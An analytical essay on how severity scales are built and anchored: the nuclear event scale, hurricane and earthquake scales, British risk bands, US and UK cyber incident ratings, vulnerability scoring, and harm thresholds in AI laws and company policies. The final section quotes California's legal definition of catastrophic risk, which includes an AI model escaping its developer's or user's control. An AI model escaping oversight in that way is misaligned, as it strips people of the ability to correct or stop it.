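In 1990, four years after the Chernobyl accident, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a nuclear body of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, brought experts together to write the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). The experts borrowed from scales that France and Japan already used. But according to the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), a key consideration was to separate smaller and more local events clearly from Chernobyl, which is rated 7, the highest level. For this reason,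 the manual puts the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island at level 5 and an event in which radiation kills one person at level 4.

### Seven levels, three criteria

Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Raters judge an event on three criteria and assign it the highest of the three ratings.

**People and the environment.** For smaller events, raters look at radiation doses and how many people received them. For large accidents, they use the amount of radioactive material that escaped, because quick evacuation can keep doses low even after a very large release. To add up different substances, they convert each into the amount of iodine-131 that would give people the same dose. They multiply caesium-137 by 40 and strontium-90 by 20, and count noble gases such as xenon as practically zero. They express the total in terabecquerels (TBq), each equal to a trillion radioactive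 decays per second.

The criterion for **barriers at the site** covers cases such as a reactor core melting inside a containment building that holds, where hardly anything escapes but only one barrier is left. It applies only to large facilities and goes no higher than level 5.

Nuclear plants have several layers of protection, so that one can fail without harming anybody. The defence-in-depth criterion covers events in which some layers failed and the rest held, and its highest rating is level 3. Without it, the great majority of reported events would score 0.

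| Level | Name | Release (TBq, as iodine-131) | Other ways to reach the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | above about 50,000 | none |
| 6 | Serious accident | 5,000–50,000 | radiation kills more than about 30 people |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | 500–5,000 | more than a few per cent of a reactor's fuel melts; radiation kills more than three people |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | tens to 500 | radiation kills somebody; over 0.1% of the core's radioactive material leaves the fuel |
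| 3 | Serious incident | – | a non-fatal radiation injury; a near accident with no protection left |
| 2 | Incident | – | a worker's dose exceeds the yearly legal limit |
| 1 | Anomaly | – | a member of the public's dose exceeds the yearly limit |
| 0 | Below scale | – | no safety significance |

The tenfold step holds only in the release column. In the last column, four deaths rank one level above a single death, and no number of deaths can raise an event to level 7. Level 5 therefore includes very different events. One of the IAEA's worked examples closely matches the 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, where scrap collectors broke open a radiotherapy source and four people died. Another matches the 1957 fire at Windscale in England, which released the equivalent of 1,300–2,300 TBq. Three Mile Island is also rated level 5, though it injured nobody.

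### Rating the three accidents

The worked examples leave out names and alter some details, but one is recognisably Three Mile Island. Coolant escaped through a stuck valve, the operators switched off the emergency water, and more than 10% of the fuel melted. The containment held. Nobody outside could have received more than 0.8 millisieverts, less than most people get from natural sources in a year, so the criterion for people and the environment gives 0. Defence in depth can't give more than 3, but the melted fuel gives 5, so the event is rated 5.

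For Chernobyl, Scientific American's *Nuclear Mishap or Meltdown?* points out that the accident met all three criteria, but only the release can take an event above 6. The manual's version of the sum is:

- iodine-131: 1,800,000 TBq × 1 = 1,800,000
- caesium-137 and other caesium: 85,000 TBq × 40 = 3,400,000
- strontium-90: 10,000 TBq × 20 = 200,000

That makes 5.4 million TBq, which is 108 times the amount at which level 7 begins.

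Fukushima was much harder to rate, because the tsunami exceeded TEPCO's estimates and cut the power to the instruments. The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) reconstructs what raters could have known in the first days. The reactors had no cooling, which justified level 3 at once under the defence-in-depth criterion. The state of the fuel could have justified any level from 0 to 5, and the release any level from 0 to 7. Raters could honestly have announced only "at least level 3", and then "at least level 5" once it was clear that fuel had melted. Japan instead started at level 4 and raised the rating in steps, announcing level 7 on 12 April 2011, a month after the tsunami.

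By then there were estimates of the release, which Smythe's *Appendix* (2011) lists as 630,000 TBq in April, 770,000 in June and 1,592,000 in October. The highest is two and a half times the lowest, but even the lowest is more than twelve times the threshold for level 7, so the uncertainty did not affect the rating.

### What the top level merges

Chernobyl released between three and nine times as much as Fukushima, depending on which estimate for Fukushima is right. That is a big difference, though it is less than one of the scale's own tenfold steps. The trouble is that level 7 has no upper limit, so it would also hold an accident a thousand times worse than either. If the steps carried on past 50,000 TBq, the ratings would look like this:

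| Accident | Release (TBq, as iodine-131) | Official level | Level if the steps continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale, 1957 | 1,300–2,300 | 5 | 5 |
| Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 | 20,500 | 6 | 6 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 630,000–1,592,000 | 7 | 8 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 5,400,000 | 7 | 9 |

Kyshtym was an explosion in a tank of nuclear waste. Chernobyl's release was about 260 times as large, according to the manual for the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), and it ranks one level higher on that scale.

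The scale's designers used Chernobyl to set the top level, but they put the threshold for that level at about a hundredth of Chernobyl's size. If they had reserved the top level for accidents as large as Chernobyl, Fukushima would have been rated lower, which may be roughly what people expected in 2011. Instead, both accidents received the top rating, which had come to stand for Chernobyl. History News Network's *Comparing Chernobyl and Fukushima* notes that no other accident had received that rating before Fukushima.

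Merrifield, a former American nuclear regulator, wrote two weeks later that the announcement had heightened international concern about the accident's severity and whether it might get worse. *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* (Merrifield, 2011) was written to calm that concern. The rating probably jumped partly because of how the releases were counted. Japanese officials at first rated each damaged reactor as a separate incident, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *How can Fukushima crisis be rated as severe as Chernobyl?*, and the IAEA's later guidance is to add the releases from one site together and give a single rating.

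In *Fukushima Through the Prism of Chernobyl*, Perko, Prezelj and colleagues analysed 1,340 articles published in the first two months after the Fukushima accident by twelve leading newspapers in six European countries, including Russia. More than one in three mentioned Chernobyl, although Fukushima posed no direct radiation danger to the readers. Frequent mentions were associated with negative attitudes to nuclear power and a higher perceived risk from nuclear plants. The rating cannot account for all of this, because the two months include the weeks before 12 April as well as Chernobyl's 25th anniversary on 26 April, which would have drawn coverage anyway.

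The shared level also misled people about harm. The IAEA's guidance suggests an answer for journalists who ask how two level 7 accidents can have such different consequences. It explains that levels 6 and 7 depend on the amount released, regardless of the wind, the population nearby or the success of the evacuation. (A death toll can also give level 6.) At the top of the scale, INES therefore measures something closer to the amount released than to the harm done.

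### The critics and their replacements

David Smythe, a geophysicist, argued in *Physics Today* that INES mixes up two things seismologists keep apart. An earthquake has one magnitude, which describes its size at the source, and many intensities, which describe the shaking at each place. Smythe (2011), in *An objective nuclear accident magnitude scale*, also objected that INES comes in whole steps with nothing defined beyond 7, and that it is a public relations tool run by an agency whose founding aim includes spreading the use of atomic energy. He proposed a continuous magnitude instead:

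M = log₁₀(20R)

where R is the release to the air in TBq of iodine-131. The 20 lines the formula up with INES, so that level 4 ends at magnitude 4.0 and level 7 begins at 6.0. Chernobyl comes out at 8.0 and Fukushima at 7.5 on the October estimate, and there is no ceiling.

The formula seems to me a clear improvement for anyone comparing large releases, but Smythe's results depend on his inputs. Among 33 accidents, he found four far above the rest, with nothing between magnitudes 5.2 and 7.3, and concluded that a catastrophe of magnitude 7 or more should occur every 12–15 years. He rated one of the four, Three Mile Island, at 7.9, above Fukushima, because he used a disputed release figure ten times the official one and didn't discount the noble gases that made up nearly all of the release. Under the IAEA's conversion, the release was orders of magnitude below level 4, which means a magnitude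 of about 1 or less. Kyshtym, another of the four, falls from 7.3 to about 5.6 with the manual's figure. That leaves Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one such accident every 30 years, and two events are weak evidence for a separate class of catastrophe.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, reported the same cluster of four, using Smythe's magnitudes, so that finding has the same weakness. Their main contribution stands apart from it. They put a dollar cost on 174 nuclear accidents, counting damage, evacuation, clean-up and $6 million for each death, and compared the costs with the INES levels:

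- Cost rose by a factor of about 2.7 per level, where the scale's authors had aimed at ten for severity.
- Accidents at level 3 and level 4 did not differ detectably in cost.
- Only 72 of the accidents had an INES rating at all. The share was 74% in Western Europe and 20% in North America.

In a larger version with 216 events, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, calculated that Fukushima would need a level of 10.6 to fit the pattern. Much of the gap above level 7 comes from the shallow slope of their line. Fukushima's $166 billion cost is about 37 times what the line predicts for level 7. That excess is worth more than three and a half levels if each level multiplies the cost by 2.7, but it would be worth only about one and a half if each level multiplied the cost by ten. They recommend replacing INES with continuous scales based on radiation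 or money, and publishing the scores for as many events as possible.

INES is meant to tell journalists and the public quickly how worried to be. It was never meant to track cost, and its defenders would say it was never meant to be a measuring instrument. The IAEA encourages countries to share ratings within 24 hours if they can, suggests provisional ratings when facts are missing, and warns against using the scale to direct an emergency response or to compare countries' safety records. It keeps the level descriptions vague ("tens of thousands") because early estimates of a release are only approximate. Smythe's magnitude would have been no use in the first days of Fukushima, because nobody knew R, the size of the release.

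This defence works well for the lower levels. Most events are small, and a resident who hears "level 1" knows immediately that the problem is far less serious than Chernobyl. It works less well for the worst accidents, where ratings rose slowly (Japan took a month to go from 4 to 7) and a release figure was available by the time the top level was assigned. An agency could announce the level first and add the magnitude when it has one.

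### Hurricanes and earthquakes

Before Fukushima, the IAEA Bulletin (2008) introduced INES by comparing it to the Richter scale for earthquakes and the Saffir–Simpson scale for hurricanes. Both of those scales grade physical force. They avoid some of the problems of INES, but their own weakness is that they don't measure harm.

Earthquake magnitude has no top level, so earthquakes of very different sizes get different numbers, but a higher magnitude doesn't always mean more deaths. The magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Haiti in January 2010 killed, by most estimates, more than 100,000 people. The magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile a few weeks later released about 500 times as much energy but killed about 500 people. Chile had stronger buildings, and its earthquake struck further from a capital city. Seismologists don't treat magnitude as a severity rating and use a separate intensity scale for an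 earthquake's effects.

The Saffir–Simpson scale rates hurricanes by their highest sustained wind, with category 1 starting at 74 miles per hour, category 3 at 111 and category 5 at 157. The engineer Herbert Saffir and the meteorologist Robert Simpson developed it around 1970, and for decades the published table also gave a typical storm surge for each category. The table included past hurricanes such as Camille as examples, but the thresholds weren't based on them.

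Katrina was a category 5 over the Gulf of Mexico but had weakened to category 3 when it came ashore. The table in use in 2005 gave a surge of 9 to 12 feet for that category, and Mississippi got the 27.8 feet described earlier. Besides the storm's width, one reason was that it was still pushing water that its stronger winds had set moving the day before. Forecasters still warned of surges of up to 28 feet. The category did more to distort how people remember the storm, as a "category 3" that somehow did worse than Camille, a category 5. The weather service took the surge figures out of the scale by 2010. That made the scale more accurate, but it now measures wind, which is the smaller danger because water causes most of the deaths in American hurricanes.

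Category 5 has no upper limit either. In 2024 the climate scientists Michael Wehner and James Kossin proposed a hypothetical category 6 starting at 192 miles per hour. Of the 197 storms that reached category 5 between 1980 and 2021, five would have qualified, all since 2013. Wind pressure grows with the square of the speed, so a wind of 192 miles per hour pushes on a wall about one and a half times as hard as one of 157, the minimum for category 5. Simpson had argued long before that winds at the bottom of category 5 already wreck buildings however well engineers design them, which leaves little for a higher category to describe. If he was right, grouping the strongest storms together loses very little, whereas grouping the largest nuclear releases loses more because a release can always spread over more land. A sixth category would also still leave out storm surge.

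### The British bands

The bands in the UK's National Risk Register are closer to INES, because they grade consequences, but no Chernobyl seems to stand behind their fivefold steps for deaths. The steps for money are tenfold, and the mismatch has a side effect that is easy to miss. If an event just reaches a level by deaths, and another just reaches it by cost, the register treats them as equally bad, and so implies a price for a death:

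| Level | Deaths at threshold | Cost at threshold | Implied cost per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | £10 million | £1.1 million |
| 3 | 41 | £100 million | £2.4 million |
| 4 | 201 | £1 billion | £5 million |
| 5 | 1,001 | £10 billion | £10 million |

By the top of the scale, the threshold for financial losses has risen about nine times as much as the threshold for deaths, which was probably not intended.

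The bands distinguish fairly well between disasters that people in Britain remember, whether or not this was intended. The Grenfell Tower fire (72 deaths), the Aberfan colliery disaster (144) and the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster (167) are all level 3, while the Lockerbie bombing (270) and the 1953 flood are level 4. Covid-19, which killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, would be level 8 if the fivefold steps continued past level 5.

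## How are cyber incidents graded, and which attacks set the levels?

Governments also grade cyber attacks, but the harm is harder to measure than a release of radioactive material or a death toll. An attacker may steal data, stop a factory, or get into a network and wait, and the victim may not know for weeks how bad the damage is. The main cyber scales measure different things, so the same attack can rank high on one and low on another.

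### The American levels

In July 2016 President Obama issued a directive on how federal agencies should respond to cyber incidents, and the White House published a six-level severity scale with it. The level descriptions below are shortened from the *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks.

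| Level | Name | Level description |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Emergency (black) | An imminent threat to large-scale critical infrastructure, the government's stability or American lives |
| 4 | Severe (red) | Likely to have a significant effect on national interests such as public safety, security or the economy |
| 3 | High (orange) | Likely to have a demonstrable effect on them |
| 2 | Medium (yellow) | May affect them |
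| 1 | Low (green) | Unlikely to affect them |
| 0 | Baseline (blue or white) | Highly unlikely to affect them, or of no consequence |

Level 3 is the most important threshold. An incident at that level or above counts as "significant", and federal agencies must coordinate their response, according to a text held by the National Security Archive. CISA will also suggest that the affected agency declare a "major incident", which the agency must report to Congress within seven days.

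The levels mix severity with likelihood. From level 0 to level 3, the wording changes mainly in how likely the harm is, while from level 3 to level 4 it changes in how large the harm is. A level 2 incident could therefore be a small chance of a disaster or a fair chance of minor harm, which would fall in different places on the British risk register's grid.

The wording also leaves much to the rater's judgment. When the Christian Science Monitor asked Herbert Lin, a specialist in cyber policy, about the 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee, he put it between levels 3 and 4 and said people's views of the country's stability would depend on who won the election. *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, argues that the directive came with no standard method for ranking incidents on its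 scale.

Timothy Edgar of Brown University, quoted by the Risk and Resilience Hub, called the levels "of limited use" because every incident is unique, and thought it a waste of time to worry whether an incident is a three or a five. He has a point about three and five, since both set off the same coordination, but the difference between a two and a three has practical consequences.

### Scoring Colonial Pipeline

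CISA does have a method for individual cases, the National Cyber Incident Scoring System. It consists of eight questions, and an analyst picks an answer to each from a list. Every answer has a number of points and every question has a weight, and a weighted average of the points gives a score from 0 to 100, as the OSCE, a European security organisation, describes it:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₈)

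where s is the points for an answer, on a scale from 0 to 100, and w is the weight of the question.

In May 2021, for example, a criminal group called DarkSide encrypted office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company itself then shut down the pipeline for about six days, and petrol stations ran dry in several states.

US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, a public version of the calculator, has sample settings that differ from CISA's, so the points below are only an illustration. The published answers to each question are spaced evenly from 0 to 100, and all eight questions have equal weight. The answers to the last three questions are guesses, because CISA's own analysts answer those.

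| Question | Answer for Colonial Pipeline | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | A critical service stopped | 100 |
| Information impact | Attackers took company data | 43 |
| Recoverability | Predictable with extra resources | 33 |
| Location of the activity | Business network, level 2 of 7 | 17 |
| Observed activity | Attackers caused damage, the last of four stages | 100 |
| Type of attacker | Criminal group | 50 |
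| Dependence of other sectors | High | 75 |
| Potential national impact | High | 75 |

The points add up to 493, so the score is about 62. An analyst might object that the attackers disabled only office computers and that Colonial itself stopped the pipeline. The first answer would then be "denial of non-critical services", worth 71 points, and the score would fall to 58. Changing the weights moves the score more. With the original answers, doubling the weights of functional and potential impact raises it to 67, and doubling the weights of information and location lowers it to 55.

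CISA converts the score into a level. By the level descriptions alone, the Colonial Pipeline attack belongs at level 3 or higher, because it left petrol stations empty, which is a demonstrable effect. Whether that effect was "significant" enough for level 4 is a matter of opinion.

Colonial scores low on the location question because the attackers never reached the machinery. The highest score is for attackers inside safety systems, such as those that put out fires. The designers were presumably thinking of sabotage, but most of the harm at Colonial came from the company shutting down its own pipeline as a precaution.

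An average can also understate a catastrophe. Suppose attackers poison a city's water and kill thousands, but steal no data, and engineers have the plant running normally the next day. With equal weights, six answers worth 100 and two worth 0 give a score of 75, the same as an attack that is fairly bad in every respect. The nuclear event scale avoids this because raters keep the highest of its three ratings.

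### The National Cyber Security Centre's categories

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) numbers its categories in reverse, with 1 as the worst. According to its *Categorising UK cyber incidents*, the NCSC set up the current framework in 2018, and only its staff and law enforcement teams may assign a category.

| Category | Name | Level description (shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National cyber emergency | Sustained disruption of essential services or harm to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life |
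| 2 | Highly significant | Serious impact on central government, essential services, the economy or a large share of the population |
| 3 | Significant | Serious impact on a large organisation or local government |
| 4 | Substantial | Serious impact on a medium-sized organisation |
| 5 | Moderate | Attack on a small organisation |
| 6 | Localised | Attack on an individual |

The category also determines who responds. The NCSC leads the response to a category 3 incident, while usually only the local police respond to a category 6, according to IT Pro's *NCSC unveils new cyber attack classification system*.

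Categories 3 to 6 mostly depend on the size of the victim, which a rater can establish on the first day. This makes the scale quick to use but a poor guide to losses. A large company that loses £20 million and one that loses £900 million could both be category 3, unless someone decides that the second loss was serious for the whole economy.

### Counting organisations and pounds

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British non-profit, measures the loss directly. Its technical committee, chaired by Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, aims to rate each incident within 30 days, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*. The committee estimates the total UK loss and the number of organisations affected, then uses a grid of the two to assign a category from 1 to 5. An organisation counts as affected if it lost at least £1,000, according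 to Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks*.

Category 5 requires a loss of more than £5 billion and more than 136,000 affected organisations, according to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025). That number of organisations is about 5% of the UK total. Like the death bands in the risk register, these thresholds seem to come from arithmetic.

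In spring 2025, attackers disrupted the retailers Marks and Spencer and Co-op, leaving shelves empty and closing Marks and Spencer's online shop for weeks. The centre estimated the loss at £270–440 million and rated the attacks category 2. It treated them as one event because they came close together, used similar methods and seemed to come from the same group. Separate ratings would each have been based on a smaller loss.

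The attack on the car maker Jaguar Land Rover that August was much more expensive. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025) estimated that it cost £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Production stopped for about five weeks, and each week cost the company's British factories about £108 million in fixed costs and lost profit. These losses make up a little over a quarter of the total. The rest includes losses from the slow return to full production, the cost of rebuilding the company's computers, and the losses of suppliers and dealers. The centre assumed a recovery in early January 2026 and warned that its estimate was sensitive to that date.

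The rating was much less sensitive. Category 3 on this grid covers losses between £1 billion and £5 billion with more than 2,700 organisations affected, and the centre's whole range of estimates, £1.6–2.1 billion, falls within that loss band. As with the release from Fukushima, the level was more certain than the amount, though grouping such different losses under one rating causes some range compression.

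Computer Weekly reports that the centre also gave category 3 to the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, above the attacks on the file-transfer program MOVEit and the hospital laboratory company Synnovis. The same rating thus covers an update that disrupted thousands of firms at once and an attack that stopped a single company, Jaguar Land Rover, whose suppliers then ran out of work.

Judged by cost alone, the Jaguar Land Rover attack would be level 4 on the national risk register and the retail attacks level 3, one level higher in each case.

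Dale Peterson, a consultant on the security of industrial systems, thinks that people exaggerate attacks on such systems. Dale Peterson's *Reducing OT Incident Impact Inflation* (2026) proposes scoring severity, reach and duration from 1 to 10, multiplying them and dividing by 100. His examples come out like this:

| Incident | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | 3.9 |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | 3.7 |
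| Power cut in Ukraine, 2015 | 2.9 |
| Water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, 2021 | 0.5 |
| Water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, 2024 | 0.0 |

The Oldsmar incident was front-page news because someone appeared to have tried to poison the water, but an operator reversed the change before it could hurt anybody. Its score of 0.5 is a useful reminder that it was less severe than its fame suggests.

But multiplication pushes scores down. An incident rated 7 out of 10 on all three questions scores only 3.4. One rated 10 for severity, 10 for reach and 1 for duration scores 1.0, whereas taking the highest answer would give it 10 and a simple average would give it 7. A short, deadly attack on the whole country would therefore look catastrophic on one scale and trivial on another, even if the raters agreed about every fact.

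### Reference attacks and empty top levels

The American and NCSC level descriptions don't name any attacks. techUK's *Cyber Monitoring Centre Launched* reports that the designers of the Centre's scale analysed past attacks, including major ones on healthcare. The scale's thresholds don't obviously match any of those attacks.

WannaCry, the self-spreading ransomware that disrupted hospitals across England in May 2017, is the nearest British cyber equivalent to Chernobyl. The NCSC put it in the second-highest category, and officials said in early 2018 that this was partly because there had been no risk to life. People can therefore use WannaCry as an example of that level. The health department later estimated that the attack cost the health service £92 million. That cost alone might not have earned a rating on the Cyber Monitoring Centre's scale, which IT Brew's article describes as meant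 for events above £100 million. The two scales differ because the NCSC gives great weight to cancelled operations, which add relatively little to the financial cost.

NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine a month after WannaCry, was far more expensive, with worldwide damage that the White House put at about $10 billion. It matters to the history of these scales mostly because some insurers refused to pay, calling it an act of war. SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre* explains that small firms can't wait years for a dispute over who was behind an attack to be settled, and presents the centre as a way to make such cases clearer. A category based on losses doesn't depend on who the attacker was.

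The US drew on physical disasters instead. The *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Annexes* lists the cyber levels beside the operating levels of the federal disaster response centre. The two scales run in opposite directions, so a level 5 cyber incident corresponds to a level 1 disaster, one that needs more help than any tier of government can supply.

No incident seems to have reached the top level of either the UK or the US scale. By autumn 2025 the NCSC had never declared a category 1 emergency, although in the year to August 2025 it handled 204 incidents in its top three categories, 18 of them in category 2. As far as the public record shows, the US government has not placed any incident at level 5. In December 2020 it set up the coordination group used for incidents at level 3 and above, after Russian spies got into several federal departments through software made by SolarWinds.

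The Jaguar Land Rover attack appeared to be the costliest cyber event Britain had suffered. By the Cyber Monitoring Centre's figures, a category 5 event would have to cost at least 2.6 times as much, or £5 billion. If losses follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1, about 38% of the events that break the Jaguar Land Rover record would reach category 5. With an exponent of 2, about 14% would. Past losses may be a poor guide if attackers' tools are improving. According to *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* (Poireault, 2026), the head of the NCSC considers AI-powered malware highly likely to feature in ransomware attacks on British infrastructure by 2028.

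### Do trained raters agree?

The best evidence comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale for software flaws that companies use to decide which to fix first. A scorer answers questions about how hard a flaw is to exploit and what an attacker could do with it, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists the bands as "low" up to 3.9, "medium" from 4.0, "high" from 7.0 and "critical" from 9.0.

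A flaw in the hospital dosing software shows how much a single answer can matter. Suppose an attacker can alter doses over the network without a password, but can't read records or crash the system. In version 3.1 of CVSS, the first part of the score measures how easy the attack is, with the formula given in *From Description to Score* (2025):

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The four decimals stand for a remote attack, low complexity, no account needed and no user action needed. The impact part is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60, so the total is 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5 under the rules, or "high". If another scorer agrees about everything except that a nurse would have to click on something first, the last number in the first line becomes 0.62, the total falls to 6.43, and the score is 6.5, or "medium".

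Such disagreements are common. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Julia Wunder and colleagues (2024) asked 196 CVSS users to score common kinds of flaw and found that they answered several of the questions inconsistently. In a follow-up, 59 participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% gave different severity ratings than before. The second result is more worrying, because differences in training or employer can't explain why the same person would give different ratings. Most participants knew about the problems and still found the system useful.

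Official scores conflict too. In 2023 Jacob Baines of the security firm VulnCheck looked at about 25,000 flaws that had two scores, one from the US government's vulnerability database and another usually from the software's maker. The scores differed for 56% of them. Some differences may be reasonable, since a maker knows its product better than a government analyst does. But the maker also has a motive to make its flaws look minor.

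Better wording could remove part of the disagreement. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) notes that critics found one question in an older version of CVSS vague and outdated, and that the designers of CVSS replaced it. But no wording will make a flaw's basic score measure harm, because the score is the same whether one hospital uses the dosing software or five hundred do.

These studies measure scatter, which is a different problem from anchoring. If scorers err in random directions, averaging several scores will cancel most of the error. If they have all just read about the same famous attack, they may err in the same direction, and averaging won't help. Neither Wunder and colleagues nor Baines varied a number shown to scorers first, so we can't tell from their results whether security professionals anchor. Researchers could easily test this by giving two groups of analysts the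 same flaw, telling one group that the software's maker scored it 9.8 and the other 5.4, and comparing their answers. Since judges and estate agents anchor in experiments of this kind, it would be surprising if security analysts did not.

### "Cyber Pearl Harbor"

The best-known reference event in cyber security is a military attack, Japan's 1941 attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, which killed about 2,400 Americans. Winn Schwartau, a security writer, warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991, and in October 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, spoke of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life.

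In *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton (2019) traced the title phrase over 25 years. They found that it nearly always meant a physical catastrophe and that government officials did most to spread it, often with little evidence and without a clear idea of who would attack. They describe the criticism that this left the US watching for the wrong kind of attack in 2016, when Russia stole and leaked emails to influence an election. Lin's difficulty in placing the same hack on the new scale fits that criticism, because the hack caused no physical destruction or deaths.

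Other critics object that the phrase hides losses that build up slowly. In 2015 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress to expect ongoing low-to-moderate attacks with cumulative costs rather than a "cyber Armageddon". Severity scales can hide these losses too. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, but this was spread over about 860,000 complaints, or about $19,000 each, so almost none would register on a national scale. Most of this was fraud, but ransomware losses can add up in a similar way. Forty attacks that cost £50 million each would cost more than the one on Jaguar Land Rover, but the Cyber Monitoring Centre would probably rate none of them unless it treated them as a single event.

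It is unclear whether the US scoring system accounts for several simultaneous compromises. LIFARS, a security company, wrote in 2018 that it did not, but the OSCE reports that the American approach does consider whether incidents are connected. Neither approach would help with unconnected attacks, whose total may be unknowable anyway. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* attributes the poor figures to silent failures, indirect costs and underreporting.

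The phrase also has defenders. The political scientist James Wirtz argued in 2017 that the comparison is apt in a narrower sense, since an enemy could use a cyber attack to keep American forces from responding in time, as Japan had hoped to do. Others value the phrase because it gets attention. Panetta used it while promoting a bill to set security standards for critical infrastructure. The Senate blocked the bill a month later, and in February 2013 President Obama ordered the government to develop voluntary standards instead. How much the phrase contributed to that order is unclear.

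I think the defenders are right that somebody should plan for the worst case, but the comparison is a poor guide for rating anything else. Next to 2,400 deaths, nearly every real cyber attack looks minor, including the one on Synnovis, which a London hospital trust found had contributed to a patient's death. The comparison can also make ordinary failures look like the start of something worse. In November 2026, *Inside the U.S. Plan for a 'Black' Level Cyberattack* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reported that the top American level had returned to the news after several intrusions and large outages. Software defects, patching and old equipment had caused the outages.

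## Where do the harm thresholds in AI rules and company policies come from?

Scales for nuclear accidents and cyber attacks sort events into several levels of harm, but most AI rules set a single threshold. This threshold is easy to confuse with two other things that AI policy writers call "tiers" or "levels".

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It bans some uses, sets strict duties for "high-risk" ones and leaves most others unregulated. If the hospital dosing software from earlier sections ran on AI, it would probably count as high-risk because it helps decide medical treatment. It would be in the same class whether its worst failure would kill three people or 300.

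AI developers also rank their models by ability. Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels", and OpenAI has levels called "High" and "Critical". OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. The announcement concerned what the model might be able to do, not damage it had done.

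Levels of harm are the only one of the three kinds of "tiers" that a number can anchor, because they measure deaths, injuries or money. But capability levels depend on them. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could widen existing routes to "severe harm" and a Critical one could open new routes to it, so the company had to decide how much harm is severe.

### The thresholds and their implied price of a life

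California was the first American state to write a harm threshold for the most advanced AI models into law. In the copy held by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, uses the same wording.

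OpenAI's figures, from April 2025, are much higher. Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, gave similar figures as examples of a catastrophe. Anthropic has rewritten that policy several times, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists two new versions between February and April 2026. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the Code of Practice that companies can sign to show they comply with it includes such figures.

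| Rule or policy | Term | People | Money | Implied price per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss | $20 million |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss | $20 million |
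| OpenAI, 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Severe harm | No number | No sum | – |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | "Serious harm" to property, with no sum | – |
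| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk | No number | No sum | – |

The last column shows the money divided by the number of people, as in the earlier calculation for the British risk register. The companies' figures are very rough, since "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" could mean anything from about $20 million to $450 million per person. For comparison, the US Department of Transportation has recently valued a prevented death at about $13 million when weighing safety measures.

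A high dollar figure per life means only that a rule applies sooner to disasters that hurt people than to disasters that destroy property. It doesn't imply that Californian legislators believe a life is worth $20 million. SB 53 also counts a serious injury the same as a death, so it favours people over property even more than the figure suggests.

The labels in these rules are a poor guide to the amount of harm they cover. An event that kills 60 people passes California's threshold for "catastrophic" but is "moderate" on the British register. A loss of $1 billion (very roughly £750 million) is also moderate there. OpenAI's threshold for "severe" harm requires at least 40 times as many victims as California's threshold for "catastrophic" risk, or 200 times as much damage.

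Whether the Californian law applies also depends on more than the death toll. Suppose an advanced AI model ran the dosing software and its mistake killed 300 people. The failure would probably fall outside the law's definition, because it would not involve a weapon, a cyber attack or one of the listed crimes, and the model would not have escaped anyone's control. Under the EU Act, by contrast, a single death could make the failure a serious incident.

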